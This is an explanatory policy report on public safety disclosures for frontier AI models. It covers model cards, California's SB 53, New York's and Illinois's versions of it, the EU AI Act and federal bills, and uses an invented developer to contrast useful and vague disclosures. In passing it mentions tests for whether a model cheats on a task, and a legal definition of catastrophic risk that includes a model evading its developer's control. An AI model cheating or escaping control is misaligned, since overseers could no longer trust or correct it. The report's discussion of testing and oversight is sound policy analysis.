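# What public safety disclosures for frontier AI models should contain

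## What a public model disclosure is and who reads it

A public model disclosure is a document in which an AI developer tells people outside the company what a model is for, what it was trained on, what it does badly, and what the developer found when testing it for dangers. The leading companies published such documents for some years before any law required them to. California and the European Union now require some of this content, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. The statutes mostly specify the topics and leave the wording to the developer, so two companies can both comply while one discloses far more than the other.

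### Frontier models and how developers test them

The American safety laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. The research institute Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, describes them as large systems trained on vast datasets and reused across many applications. The same model may draft letters, write software and summarise medical papers. California's law, SB 53, counts a model as frontier if its training, including any later rounds, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

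Developers train a model in stages. They first gather an enormous collection of text, code, images and other material. The model then predicts how passages from this collection continue. Software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can produce fluent prose and working programs. Developers then shape how it uses that ability by training it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system grades the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. Because developers don't program a model's abilities line by line, they find out what it can do largely by testing it, and an outsider who cannot run the same tests depends on what the developer reports.

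A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves badly, or whether its safeguards work. Testers might ask it laboratory questions that a virologist would find hard, give it a task that is easiest to finish by cheating and see whether it cheats, or spend a week trying to coax it into answering a request it should refuse. The result is usually a score or a set of transcripts, which someone then has to interpret. Many developers commit in advance to rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, which they publish as a safety framework.

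Developers publish the results mainly in a system card, their own report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A model card is similar but often shorter. The California and New York laws require a document called a transparency report at release, and a developer may satisfy them by putting the required content in its system card.

### The 2019 model card

The format is older than frontier models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues objected that makers of electronic components routinely publish datasheets showing how a part performs under different conditions, while people who released AI models published almost nothing comparable. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and this was discovered only after the systems were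 in use.

They suggested nine headings:

- model details
- intended use
- factors (the groups of people, equipment and surroundings across which performance may vary)
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers also list unsuitable uses in the section on intended use, following the example of warning labels on food and toys. One sample warning is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one.

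The proposal included two example cards. The first, for a smile detector, broke down errors by age and sex, and showed that many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not smiling. The second covered two versions of a classifier for abusive comments. The early version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better. Mitchell and colleagues saw this change as a reason to update the card with every release.

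The proposal let developers leave private information and proprietary training techniques out of the model details. It also accepted that full information about training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", for instance because the data was proprietary, and in that case asked for basic details. One of the first two cards used this exception. The comment classifier's card said only that its training data was proprietary and consisted of comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labelled by crowdworkers.

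Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so at least some readers seem to use them. A table of errors covers most of what the buyer of a smile detector needs, but a frontier model has no single task, and its system card may run to well over a hundred pages. None of the original nine headings was for dangerous abilities such as help with weapons. The closest was ethical considerations, where the developer was to name possible harms and who might suffer them.

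### Four kinds of content

Current laws and system cards cover four kinds of content relevant to safety. The first is intended uses, which are the purposes or kinds of user for which the developer says it made the model. The second is training data, which developers usually disclose through a training-data summary that describes the data publicly without releasing it. The third is safety evaluations, including which tests the developer ran, how it ran them and what the results were. The fourth is capability limits, a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

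A capability limit can be a task the model cannot do reliably or at all, such as reading values off a crowded chart. It can also be a level of dangerous ability that the developer judges the model not to have reached, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen. A few dozen recorded failures are enough to show that a model misreads charts, but to show that it cannot guide someone through making a pathogen, testers have to demonstrate that they tried hard to draw the ability out, because a half-hearted attempt can fail even when the model has the ability.

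Developers also have different incentives when reporting unreliability and when reporting dangerous abilities. Admitting that a model misreads charts may reduce sales, while finding that it lacks a dangerous ability can clear the way for a release with lighter safeguards. Companies are therefore likely to say little about unreliability and to sound confident that danger is absent, and readers should probably take both tendencies into account.

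### The readers and their decisions

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven groups who might use a model card, among them policymakers and people affected by a model's output. For a frontier model, it is more useful to start from the decisions readers have to make. A user has to decide whether to rely on an answer or check it. A business that builds a product on the model has to decide whether the model is good enough for the job and what checks to add. The EU AI Act has a separate list, *Annex XII*, of what a model's provider must tell these businesses, beginning with the tasks the model is meant to perform and the acceptable-use policies that apply. A researcher needs the method as well as the score to decide whether to accept a reported result or try to reproduce it.

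Copyright holders want to know whether a developer used their books, photographs or articles, so they can decide whether to ask for a licence, object or sue. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, the EU's training-data summary should help them judge what types of content the developer used and how far it respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining (the automated analysis of works in bulk). That information would not be enough to tell a novelist whether the developer used a particular novel.

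Regulators use disclosures to decide whether to open an inquiry, and investors use them to judge whether a company's price reflects the lawsuits and restrictions it may face. Brookings expects transparency reports to become normal in procurement and fundraising, which would give companies a commercial reason to write them well. But it also asks whether the reports will "drift toward boilerplate".

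No single document suits all these people. A researcher wants a fifty-page account of test methods, but a user would struggle to find the one line they need in it. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a related concern, that model cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

### Telling useful detail from protective detail

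A useful detail is a specific statement that a reader can act on or check, while a protective detail mainly shields the publisher from liability, competition or scrutiny. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether a named reader can act on the statement, whether someone could show it to be false, and whether the same words would fit any model.

Take two invented sentences about one model:

> In 500 test summaries of Portuguese hospital notes, the model left out a drug allergy 31 times, so a clinician should check every summary against the notes.

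> The model may occasionally produce inaccurate or incomplete output, and users should exercise appropriate care.

The sentence about allergies describes only this model on this task, and a hospital can act on it by assigning a clinician to the check or buying something else. Another team could contradict it by running a similar test and finding a very different rate. The sentence about appropriate care gives the hospital nothing to do that it wouldn't have done anyway. No experiment could refute "may occasionally", and the developer could paste the line into the card of every model it releases. The line is still true, and a company lawyer would be right to want it there, since the company could cite it if a patient is harmed. But it becomes a problem when the developer gives this general warning instead of the count.

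Sentences in real disclosures are often useful in some ways but not others. The 2019 card for the comment classifier said that the model was not intended for fully automated moderation. A website can act on that statement, and it is specific enough that it would make no sense for a smile detector. But it describes an intention, so no test of the model could show it to be false. If the card had included the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags, the website would have had a reason for the advice and a figure to check.

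Precision can also hurt the publisher. A competitor's sales team or a plaintiff's lawyer can use the figure of 31 omissions against it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule gives readers some protection, but it may also push cautious companies towards vagueness, since a vague sentence is hard to prove false.

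The three questions establish whether a statement contains anything for an auditor to check, but they don't detect lies, since a made-up figure can pass all three. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that standard formats could soon prevent misleading cards, and they also recommended outside audits.

### What counts as a trade secret

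The law expressly recognises trade secrecy as a reason for companies to withhold information. Under California's Civil Code and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. EU law applies much the same test.

Suppose a bakery lists flour, butter, sugar and ginger on its biscuit packets. The ingredients are public, but the exact proportions and baking times may well be a trade secret if rivals would pay to know them and the bakery keeps the recipe locked up and binds its staff to confidentiality. A rival who buys the biscuit and works out the recipe breaks no trade-secret law. If the bakery prints the proportions on the packet, it permanently loses trade-secret protection for them.

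An AI developer that says its model learned from public web pages is doing something like listing ingredients, while disclosing the data mixture, meaning the proportions of web text, code, books and other material, is closer to sharing the recipe. Much of the argument over training data is about details that fall between these two, such as the names of particular datasets or the size of each.

### What the laws ask for

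No law in force makes a developer publish all four kinds of content. SB 53 focuses on intended uses and assessments of catastrophic risk, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat its list. A separate California statute, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), deals with training data and covers generative AI offered to the public, whether or not it is at the frontier. The EU AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's page *Article 53*, divides the required information by reader and makes only the training-data summary public. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would cover all four kinds but is still a bill.

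| Law or bill | Capability limits | Training data | Intended uses | Safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Dangerous abilities only, through risk-assessment results | No | Yes | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | As in California | No | Yes | As in California |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | As in California | No | Yes | As in California, in machine-readable form |
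| AB 2013, California | No | Yes, twelve items | Only how the data serve the system's purpose | No |
| AI Act, Article 53, European Union | For businesses that build on the model | Public summary | For businesses that build on the model | In technical documentation, not public |
| H.R. 8094, federal bill | Foreseen limitations and risks | Sources, size and composition | Yes | Benchmark results and precautions in risky fields |

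## California's transparency report and its versions in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois later followed the pattern set by California's SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it makes a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an older one, available to outsiders. Large developers set out in their own safety frameworks how much change counts as substantial. Every frontier developer must include seven basic items in the report. A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must add four summaries about catastrophic risk.

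### The seven basic items

The list requires little, as an invented example shows. A company called Larkspur, with revenue well under $500 million, releases a model called Heron 2. The left column below follows the statute, and the right column gives about the least Larkspur could write.

| Required item | Larkspur's entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| The developer's website | The address of Larkspur's home page |
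| A way for a person to contact the developer | An email address |
| Release date | January 12, 2027 |
| Languages supported | English, Spanish, Portuguese |
| Kinds of output supported | Text |
| Intended uses | General help with writing, analysis and programming |
| Generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | Users must follow Larkspur's acceptable-use policy |

These entries appear to satisfy all seven items, but they don't show whether Heron 2 would suit the hospital from the earlier example, which wants a model to summarise patient notes in Portuguese. Heron 2 supports Portuguese, though the act doesn't define "supported", so the model could be nearly fluent or only capable of simple conversation. Larkspur intends the model for "analysis", which may or may not include medical notes. None of the seven items concerns errors or known weaknesses, so if Larkspur's testers had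 counted 31 missing drug allergies in 500 summaries, the company could omit this and still complete the list.

None of the items concerns training data, which is the subject of AB 2013. Because Larkspur's revenue is below the threshold, it doesn't have to publish whether anyone tested Heron 2 for dangerous abilities or what the results were.

The item on intended uses has the most potential. A developer could use it to name the tasks and users it had in mind when it trained and tested the model, and a buyer with some other task would then know to be careful. But an entry such as "general help with writing, analysis and programming" would fit almost any chatbot on the market. The item on restrictions doesn't give buyers that warning either. An acceptable-use policy covers what customers may not do, such as developing weapons, so a hospital can comply with it fully while relying on the model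 for something the model does badly.

### The four summaries for large developers

A large developer must also include summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model

Deaths or damage count as catastrophic only if they come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. It might give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find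 elsewhere in much the same form. A tendency to misread charts or agree with a user's delusions falls outside the four summaries unless it could lead to such an incident.

The summaries also depend on the framework. Large developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators, and protect unreleased model weights. But each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, and the transparency report summarises the assessments that the company's framework called for. If the framework omits a kind of test, the report will have no results from that test to summarise.

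The California Legislature did not define "summary". It set no minimum length, and it didn't require developers to name their tests, give scores or describe methods. If Larkspur's revenue grew past $500 million, it might add this to its next report:

> We assessed Heron 3 for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It did not reach any of our thresholds. An outside evaluator tested the model before release. We applied the safeguards that our framework specifies.

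The passage mentions all four subjects, but California's Attorney General could argue that four sentences don't summarise months of testing, and that "an outside evaluator tested the model" doesn't convey the extent of the evaluator's involvement. The second argument seems stronger to me, because "extent" at least implies some measure of quantity, while the act gives a court very little guidance on how long a summary should be.

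A biosecurity researcher who read the passage would still not know which tasks the testers set, how close the model came to a threshold, or how long the evaluator had to test it. The researcher needs those details to judge how hard the testers tried, and therefore how far to trust the second sentence.

### System cards, redactions and false statements

SB 53 lets companies use a system card instead of a separate report, which suits those that already wrote long system cards before the law. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it and many other frontier companies already followed. It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to disclose less. For companies that already did this, SB 53 sets a low minimum. The act encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but does not require them to.

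Developers may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without exposing what they are protecting. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The act doesn't expressly give any official the right to see that text on request.

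The duty to justify redactions helps readers most when a developer publishes a detailed report. If Larkspur published a forty-page account of its biological tests with two pages blacked out, readers would know that something was missing and roughly why. But a company can avoid the duty by leaving sensitive material out of the public document from the start. If Larkspur published only the four sentences above, it would have no redactions to explain.

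Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the rule from the other side, arguing that the state should not require developers to disclose anything containing trade secrets or other confidential information. That would spare companies some work, but readers would lose the notice they could use to see where to ask questions.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers what any frontier developer says about managing that risk and what large developers say about following their own frameworks. The same good-faith exception applies to these statements. The ban doesn't cover false claims about ordinary reliability, so an exaggerated claim about a model's medical summaries would be illegal only if it broke another law.

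A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant report, makes a banned statement, fails to report a serious safety incident, or departs from its own framework. For the smallest company in this class, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue under these provisions, though outsiders can complain, as a watchdog group did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

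The penalty section covers only large developers. At its original size, Larkspur would have a legal duty to publish the seven items but would face no fine under the act for leaving them out. Large developers can be penalized for departing from their frameworks, which makes their published promises enforceable. This is one of the law's strengths, but like the ban on false statements, it also gives developers a reason to write vaguely.

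### What legislators removed in 2025

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have produced a much fuller report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing, set out amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted. The table compares those amendments with the law as enacted.

| Subject | Bill with the July 2025 amendments | Law as enacted |
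|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Capability thresholds | Whether the model reached one, and what the developer did about it | No separate item in the report |
| Decision to release | Reasoning, process and limitations of the assessments | No item |
| Outside evaluators | Time and extent of access, independence, and limits on what they could disclose | Extent of involvement |
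| Risks from the developer's internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Independent audits | Yearly, from 2030 | None |

The committee's staff said that including a developer's thresholds would let outside experts test the model against them and see whether they reached the same result. Some companies already published results measured against their own thresholds. Google, for example, had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that later versions might reach the critical level within months. This is more useful to a reader than a statement that the company assessed cyber risk, because it shows that the risk is rising and roughly when it might become critical.

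A second analysis by the committee's staff, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed how legislators had narrowed the bill by September 11 to address opponents' objections. They had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also added the seven-item list at this stage, as a lighter duty for developers below the new threshold. The business groups thanked legislators for reducing the detail required in frameworks and for the change to summaries in transparency reports, but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

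Both analyses describe the bill as prescribing no particular standards. Developers could choose their own tests and thresholds under both the July and September versions. The July version would also have required them to explain why their evidence supported their conclusions and what its limitations were, but the September version dropped most of this requirement.

### New York's version

New York's legislature made a similar change. The RAISE Act that it passed in 2025 required independent audits and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement text from the New York State Senate, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the audit requirement, adds a transparency report, and lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

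New York's transparency report requirements match California's almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains the same seven items and four summaries, the same permission to use a system card, and the same rules on redactions and false statements. It leaves out the sentence encouraging best practice. It also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the topics in their frameworks, while California requires only a description of how they approach them. The added wording could matter in an enforcement case, but it applies to the framework, so a transparency report in New York can contain as little detail as one in California.

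The larger difference is that New York can add to the list without passing another law. A new office within the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the act, and may consider additional publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. It could, for example, try to require developers to publish the names of tests or how long an outside evaluator had access. SB 53 gives no California agency an equivalent power to set the content of a transparency report. The state's Office of Emergency Services can make rules that let federal incident-reporting standards stand in for the state's own, and its Department of Technology must recommend updates to definitions such as "frontier model" each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The September amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law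 covers.

### Illinois and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as modelled substantially on the California and New York acts (*Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly repeats both lists and has the same maximum penalties as New York's act.

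Illinois makes one small change to the report by requiring large developers to provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then collect and compare summaries from many companies, which would be useful if every company reported the same fields. The act doesn't specify any fields, so Larkspur could satisfy the format rule by publishing its four sentences in a machine-readable file.

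The audit requirement is a bigger departure. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the section of the act that covers the framework, the transparency report and the ban on false statements. This duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

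The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The Attorney General is also entitled only to a redacted version.

Readers benefit mainly because someone outside the company will compare the public text with the full one. If Larkspur blacked out an embarrassing test result and called it a trade secret, an auditor could object. But the act requires the auditor only to check compliance, not to repeat the developer's tests, and an auditor could properly find that a four-sentence summary met a duty to provide a summary. Illinois, like California, did not define "summary", so how much the audits improve the reports will depend on how strictly auditors read that word.

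Illinois requires the transparency report from 2027 but the framework only from 2028, even though the four summaries concern assessments made under that framework. The gap may not matter much in practice, since California already requires large frontier developers to have a framework.

### How much detail to require

One argument for a flexible duty is that the technology changes quickly. If a statute named particular tests, developers might have to keep running them long after they had stopped being useful for newer models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SB 53's stricter predecessor, in 2024, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then convened a working group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its principle was "trust but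 verify". In the report's view, companies know most about their own models, so the state should have them disclose their risks and safeguards and have others check those disclosures.

Anthropic made much the same argument for SB 53, preferring disclosure to the technical mandates in the vetoed bill. The approach has spread to other states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies sees signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

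This is a good argument against writing test methods into a statute, but a weaker one for leaving "summary" undefined. A legislature could let developers choose their own tests and still require them to name each test, give the result, and state what the test could not show. Those requirements would still apply after the tests went out of date. The July version of SB 53 came close to this approach, which suggests that California did not have to choose between rigid rules and vague ones.

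Security is a better reason for withholding some details. The working group distinguished general information about a model's risks, which developers can publish safely, from specific vulnerabilities, which they should first disclose to the people who can fix them. On that view, a developer could publish a model's score on a biological test and how long the testers worked, but withhold the questions and the prompts that got past the model's safeguards.

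The main objection to all three laws is that too few people can verify what companies publish. The working group accepted that transparency alone was not enough, partly because developers don't fully understand their own models' risks, and it called for third-party assessment. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment.

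SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, lets the Attorney General sue over false statements, and protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations. But legislators removed contractors from that protection, so, as the committee's September analysis noted, it doesn't cover outside auditors or red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses). They are among the people best placed to notice that a published summary doesn't match the tests.

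The usual objection to requiring audits now is that there aren't yet enough qualified auditors or agreed standards. Commenters raised this with the working group in 2025, and it explains why the July bill would have delayed audits until 2030. Illinois has allowed less time. The shortage is a reason to phase audits in, but it doesn't justify thin reports. If anything, it makes detail more valuable, because outside researchers can check a named test and its score without waiting for more auditors.

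In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide defends combining flexibility with independent checking, arguing that governments need better evidence before they can write better rules. It treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as an open choice, one of several early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. It also recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models. Its support for the approach is well informed but not disinterested. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group, is one of the writers and has since joined Anthropic, while another contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

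California legislators have already revisited verification. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in December on a proposal to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

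## The federal bill that would require all four kinds of information

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require transparency reports but don't require them to cover training data or ordinary reliability. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, would cover both. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it on March 26. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, to write disclosure regulations within a year of enactment. The regulations would apply 90 days after the FTC issued them.

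H.R. 8094 would let the Commission decide how much companies must write on each subject, which SB 53 largely leaves to the developer. The Commission could, for instance, require companies to give the number of test cases beside every score. The bill lists eight subjects that the regulations must include, so the usefulness of the disclosures would depend heavily on how the Commission wrote the rules for each.

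### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to foundation models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained on broad data, generally with at least a billion parameters. A company or nonprofit that offers such a model, or services based on one, would have to comply if the model met any of four tests:

- It performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, consumers, civil rights or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
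- It has more than 10 million monthly users.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.

Only the last test matches SB 53, so the bill would also cover a popular chatbot trained with much less computing power. The first test is so broad that some developers might not know whether the bill applied to them. For example, a model that is good at screening job applicants arguably poses a significant risk to civil rights. The Commission would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that it was covered before taking enforcement action.

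The bill has no revenue threshold, so the invented company Larkspur would have to make the full set of disclosures for Heron 2. A covered company that built its model on another company's would only have to link to the original model's disclosure page, if that page complied, and report any significant changes it made.

### Useful and vague answers

The table shows two invented entries for each of the five subjects that matter most here. The vague entries could comply if the Commission's regulations did little more than repeat the bill.

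| Subject in the bill | A useful entry for Heron 2 | A vague entry that could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data and how the company collected them | Web pages that our crawler gathered from 2022 to June 2026, skipping sites that blocked it; medical textbooks licensed from two publishers; users' chats, unless they opted out | Public, licensed and user-provided data, collected by various methods |
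| Size and composition of the data | About 12 trillion tokens, 3% of them Portuguese; nearly all the medical text is in English | Trillions of tokens in many languages |
| Intended purposes | Drafting and summarising business documents; we did not design it for clinical notes | General help with writing, analysis and programming |
| Foreseen limitations or risks | Left out a drug allergy in 31 of 500 summaries of Portuguese hospital notes | May produce inaccurate output |
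| Performance under evaluation | 81% on a named public set of medical questions in English and 64% in Portuguese, with one attempt per question and no web search | A high score on one well-known mathematics test |

A hospital reading the useful column would have reason to expect trouble with Portuguese medical notes, based on the composition entry, and could see from the limitations entry how much trouble Larkspur found. It could also see that its own use falls outside Larkspur's intended purposes.

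The bill would require more detail about data sources than about the data's size and composition. It calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of sources, which would give the Commission grounds to reject an entry like "public, licensed and user-provided data". For size and composition, it calls only for a "broad description", including the types of demographic and language information in the data. Larkspur could probably give ranges without disclosing its exact data mixture.

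The word "foreseen" would also reward companies for testing less. Larkspur would have a limitation to report if it tested Heron 2 on Portuguese hospital notes, but if it never ran the test, it could say that it had foreseen none. The Commission could reduce that incentive by making companies list the uses they had tested, so that a reader could see that hospital notes were missing.

On evaluations, the bill would require disclosure of performance on "public or industry standard benchmarks", which are shared sets of test questions or tasks. Other teams can often run the same benchmark, so these scores are easier to check than results from a private test. But Larkspur's own 500 summaries wouldn't count as such a benchmark, and neither would many of the tests that companies design to look for dangerous abilities. The bill also doesn't expressly require disclosure of the test method.

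The bill also names twelve sensitive fields, including medicine, weapons, elections, hiring and lending. It would require developers to disclose what precautions a model takes in these fields when a question carries a higher risk of an inaccurate or harmful answer. It does not clearly require a score in each field. For medicine, Larkspur might therefore write that Heron 2 advises people to see a doctor, without saying how often its medical answers are wrong.

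The rest of the list includes data governance, supported languages, past versions, the date the model's training data ends, and the computing power used to train and run it. Companies would also describe how they monitor and respond to harmful incidents, and how they try to align the model with a recognised risk standard or a published specification of its intended behaviour.

### What the public would see

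Companies would publish some of this information on their websites in a form consumers can read. The Commission would put substantially similar information on a central site in a machine-readable format, which would make it much easier to compare companies. Companies would give other information only to the Commission, including sensitive or personal data and anything that would compromise the model's cybersecurity.

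The bill does not specify which of its eight subjects are public and which are confidential. It requires the regulations to include all eight and companies to publish "certain information". The Commission could therefore keep part of an answer confidential, although a regulation that hid most of the information about training data and algorithms would be hard to defend, because the bill's stated purpose is to make that information public.

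The bill would let companies redact material to protect their own security, the model's security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. Unlike SB 53, it does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction. The exception for complying with federal law probably doesn't cover them, because federal trade-secret law gives owners remedies when others take their secrets but does not require owners to keep them secret. On that reading, Larkspur could not redact the names of its data sources just to keep them from a competitor.

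Developers would still have some protection. A "broad description" can leave out the exact proportions, and since the bill does not define "sensitive" information, the Commission might decide that the term covers commercial secrets and that it should receive them in confidence. A public rulemaking would then settle the question for all companies at once, which seems better for readers than letting each company claim secrecy in each document. But companies could also make the permitted redactions in what they send to the Commission, so officials might not see the full text either.

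### System cards and open-source models

The Commission would have to let companies meet some or all of the requirements by publishing the information in a larger document, such as a system card. This would save developers from writing the same thing twice, but it could make details, such as a line about drug allergies, hard to find. The Commission could still require a short page that links to each disclosure.

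The exemption for any "fully open-source model" is harder to interpret, because the bill doesn't define the phrase. Some developers release a model's weights, training data and code, while others release only the weights, which lets anyone run the model but doesn't reveal what data it was trained on. If the exemption covered both groups, developers who keep their training data secret would not have to describe it.

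The narrower reading of the exemption fits the bill better. One of the bill's four tests counts downloads, and most downloaded models have public weights. If releasing the weights were enough for the exemption, that test would cover few models. Even the narrower exemption would deprive readers of some information, since a published training dataset does not show a hospital how often the model omits an allergy.

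### Two proposals that follow California's list

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft that also covers jobs, education and cybersecurity. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the transparency report the draft would require largely matched those in the state laws. On July 23, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft.

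| | H.R. 8094 | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, size and composition | No item | No item |
| Capability limits | Foreseen limitations and risks | Dangerous abilities, through risk assessments | As in the FRONTIER Act |
| Redaction of trade secrets | Not a listed ground | Allowed, with an unredacted copy for the Commerce Department | Allowed |
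| Effect on state law | No clause | Bars state disclosure rules tied to catastrophic risk | Bars state laws on model development for three years |

Larkspur's thin entries from the previous section would also mostly satisfy the FRONTIER Act. California requires a "summary" of risk assessments and their results, while the bill requires information "relating to" them, which is no more demanding. The bill also requires "the summaries described in this subsection" to be machine-readable, although the subsection no longer describes any.

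The FRONTIER Act improves on SB 53 in two ways. First, it would forbid developers from knowingly making false statements in their reports on any required subject, subject to a good-faith exception. A knowingly false claim that Heron 2 supports Portuguese would break the law, whereas SB 53's ban covers statements about catastrophic risk. Second, it would require developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they redact, while SB 53 only requires them to keep one.

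### What would happen to state training-data law

H.R. 8094 has no clause that overrides state law, so California's training-data statute, AB 2013, would probably remain in force alongside the federal rules, except where the two directly conflicted.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in certain areas, including disclosure about a model's "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment", but only where it relates to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 isn't about catastrophic risk, so it would probably remain in force. SB 53's transparency report is clearly in the barred area, although the word "new" makes it arguable whether the ban covers laws that states have already passed. New York's power to add publication requirements for catastrophic risk would be of little use if the federal ban applied.

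The Great American draft is a greater threat to AB 2013. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying that this would override AB 2013. The draft's text is less clear, because it preserves state laws on offering AI products to the public. California could argue that AB 2013 regulates what a company must publish when it offers a product, not how it trains the model. The Future of Privacy Forum expected disputes of this kind, since many state laws do not separate development from deployment.

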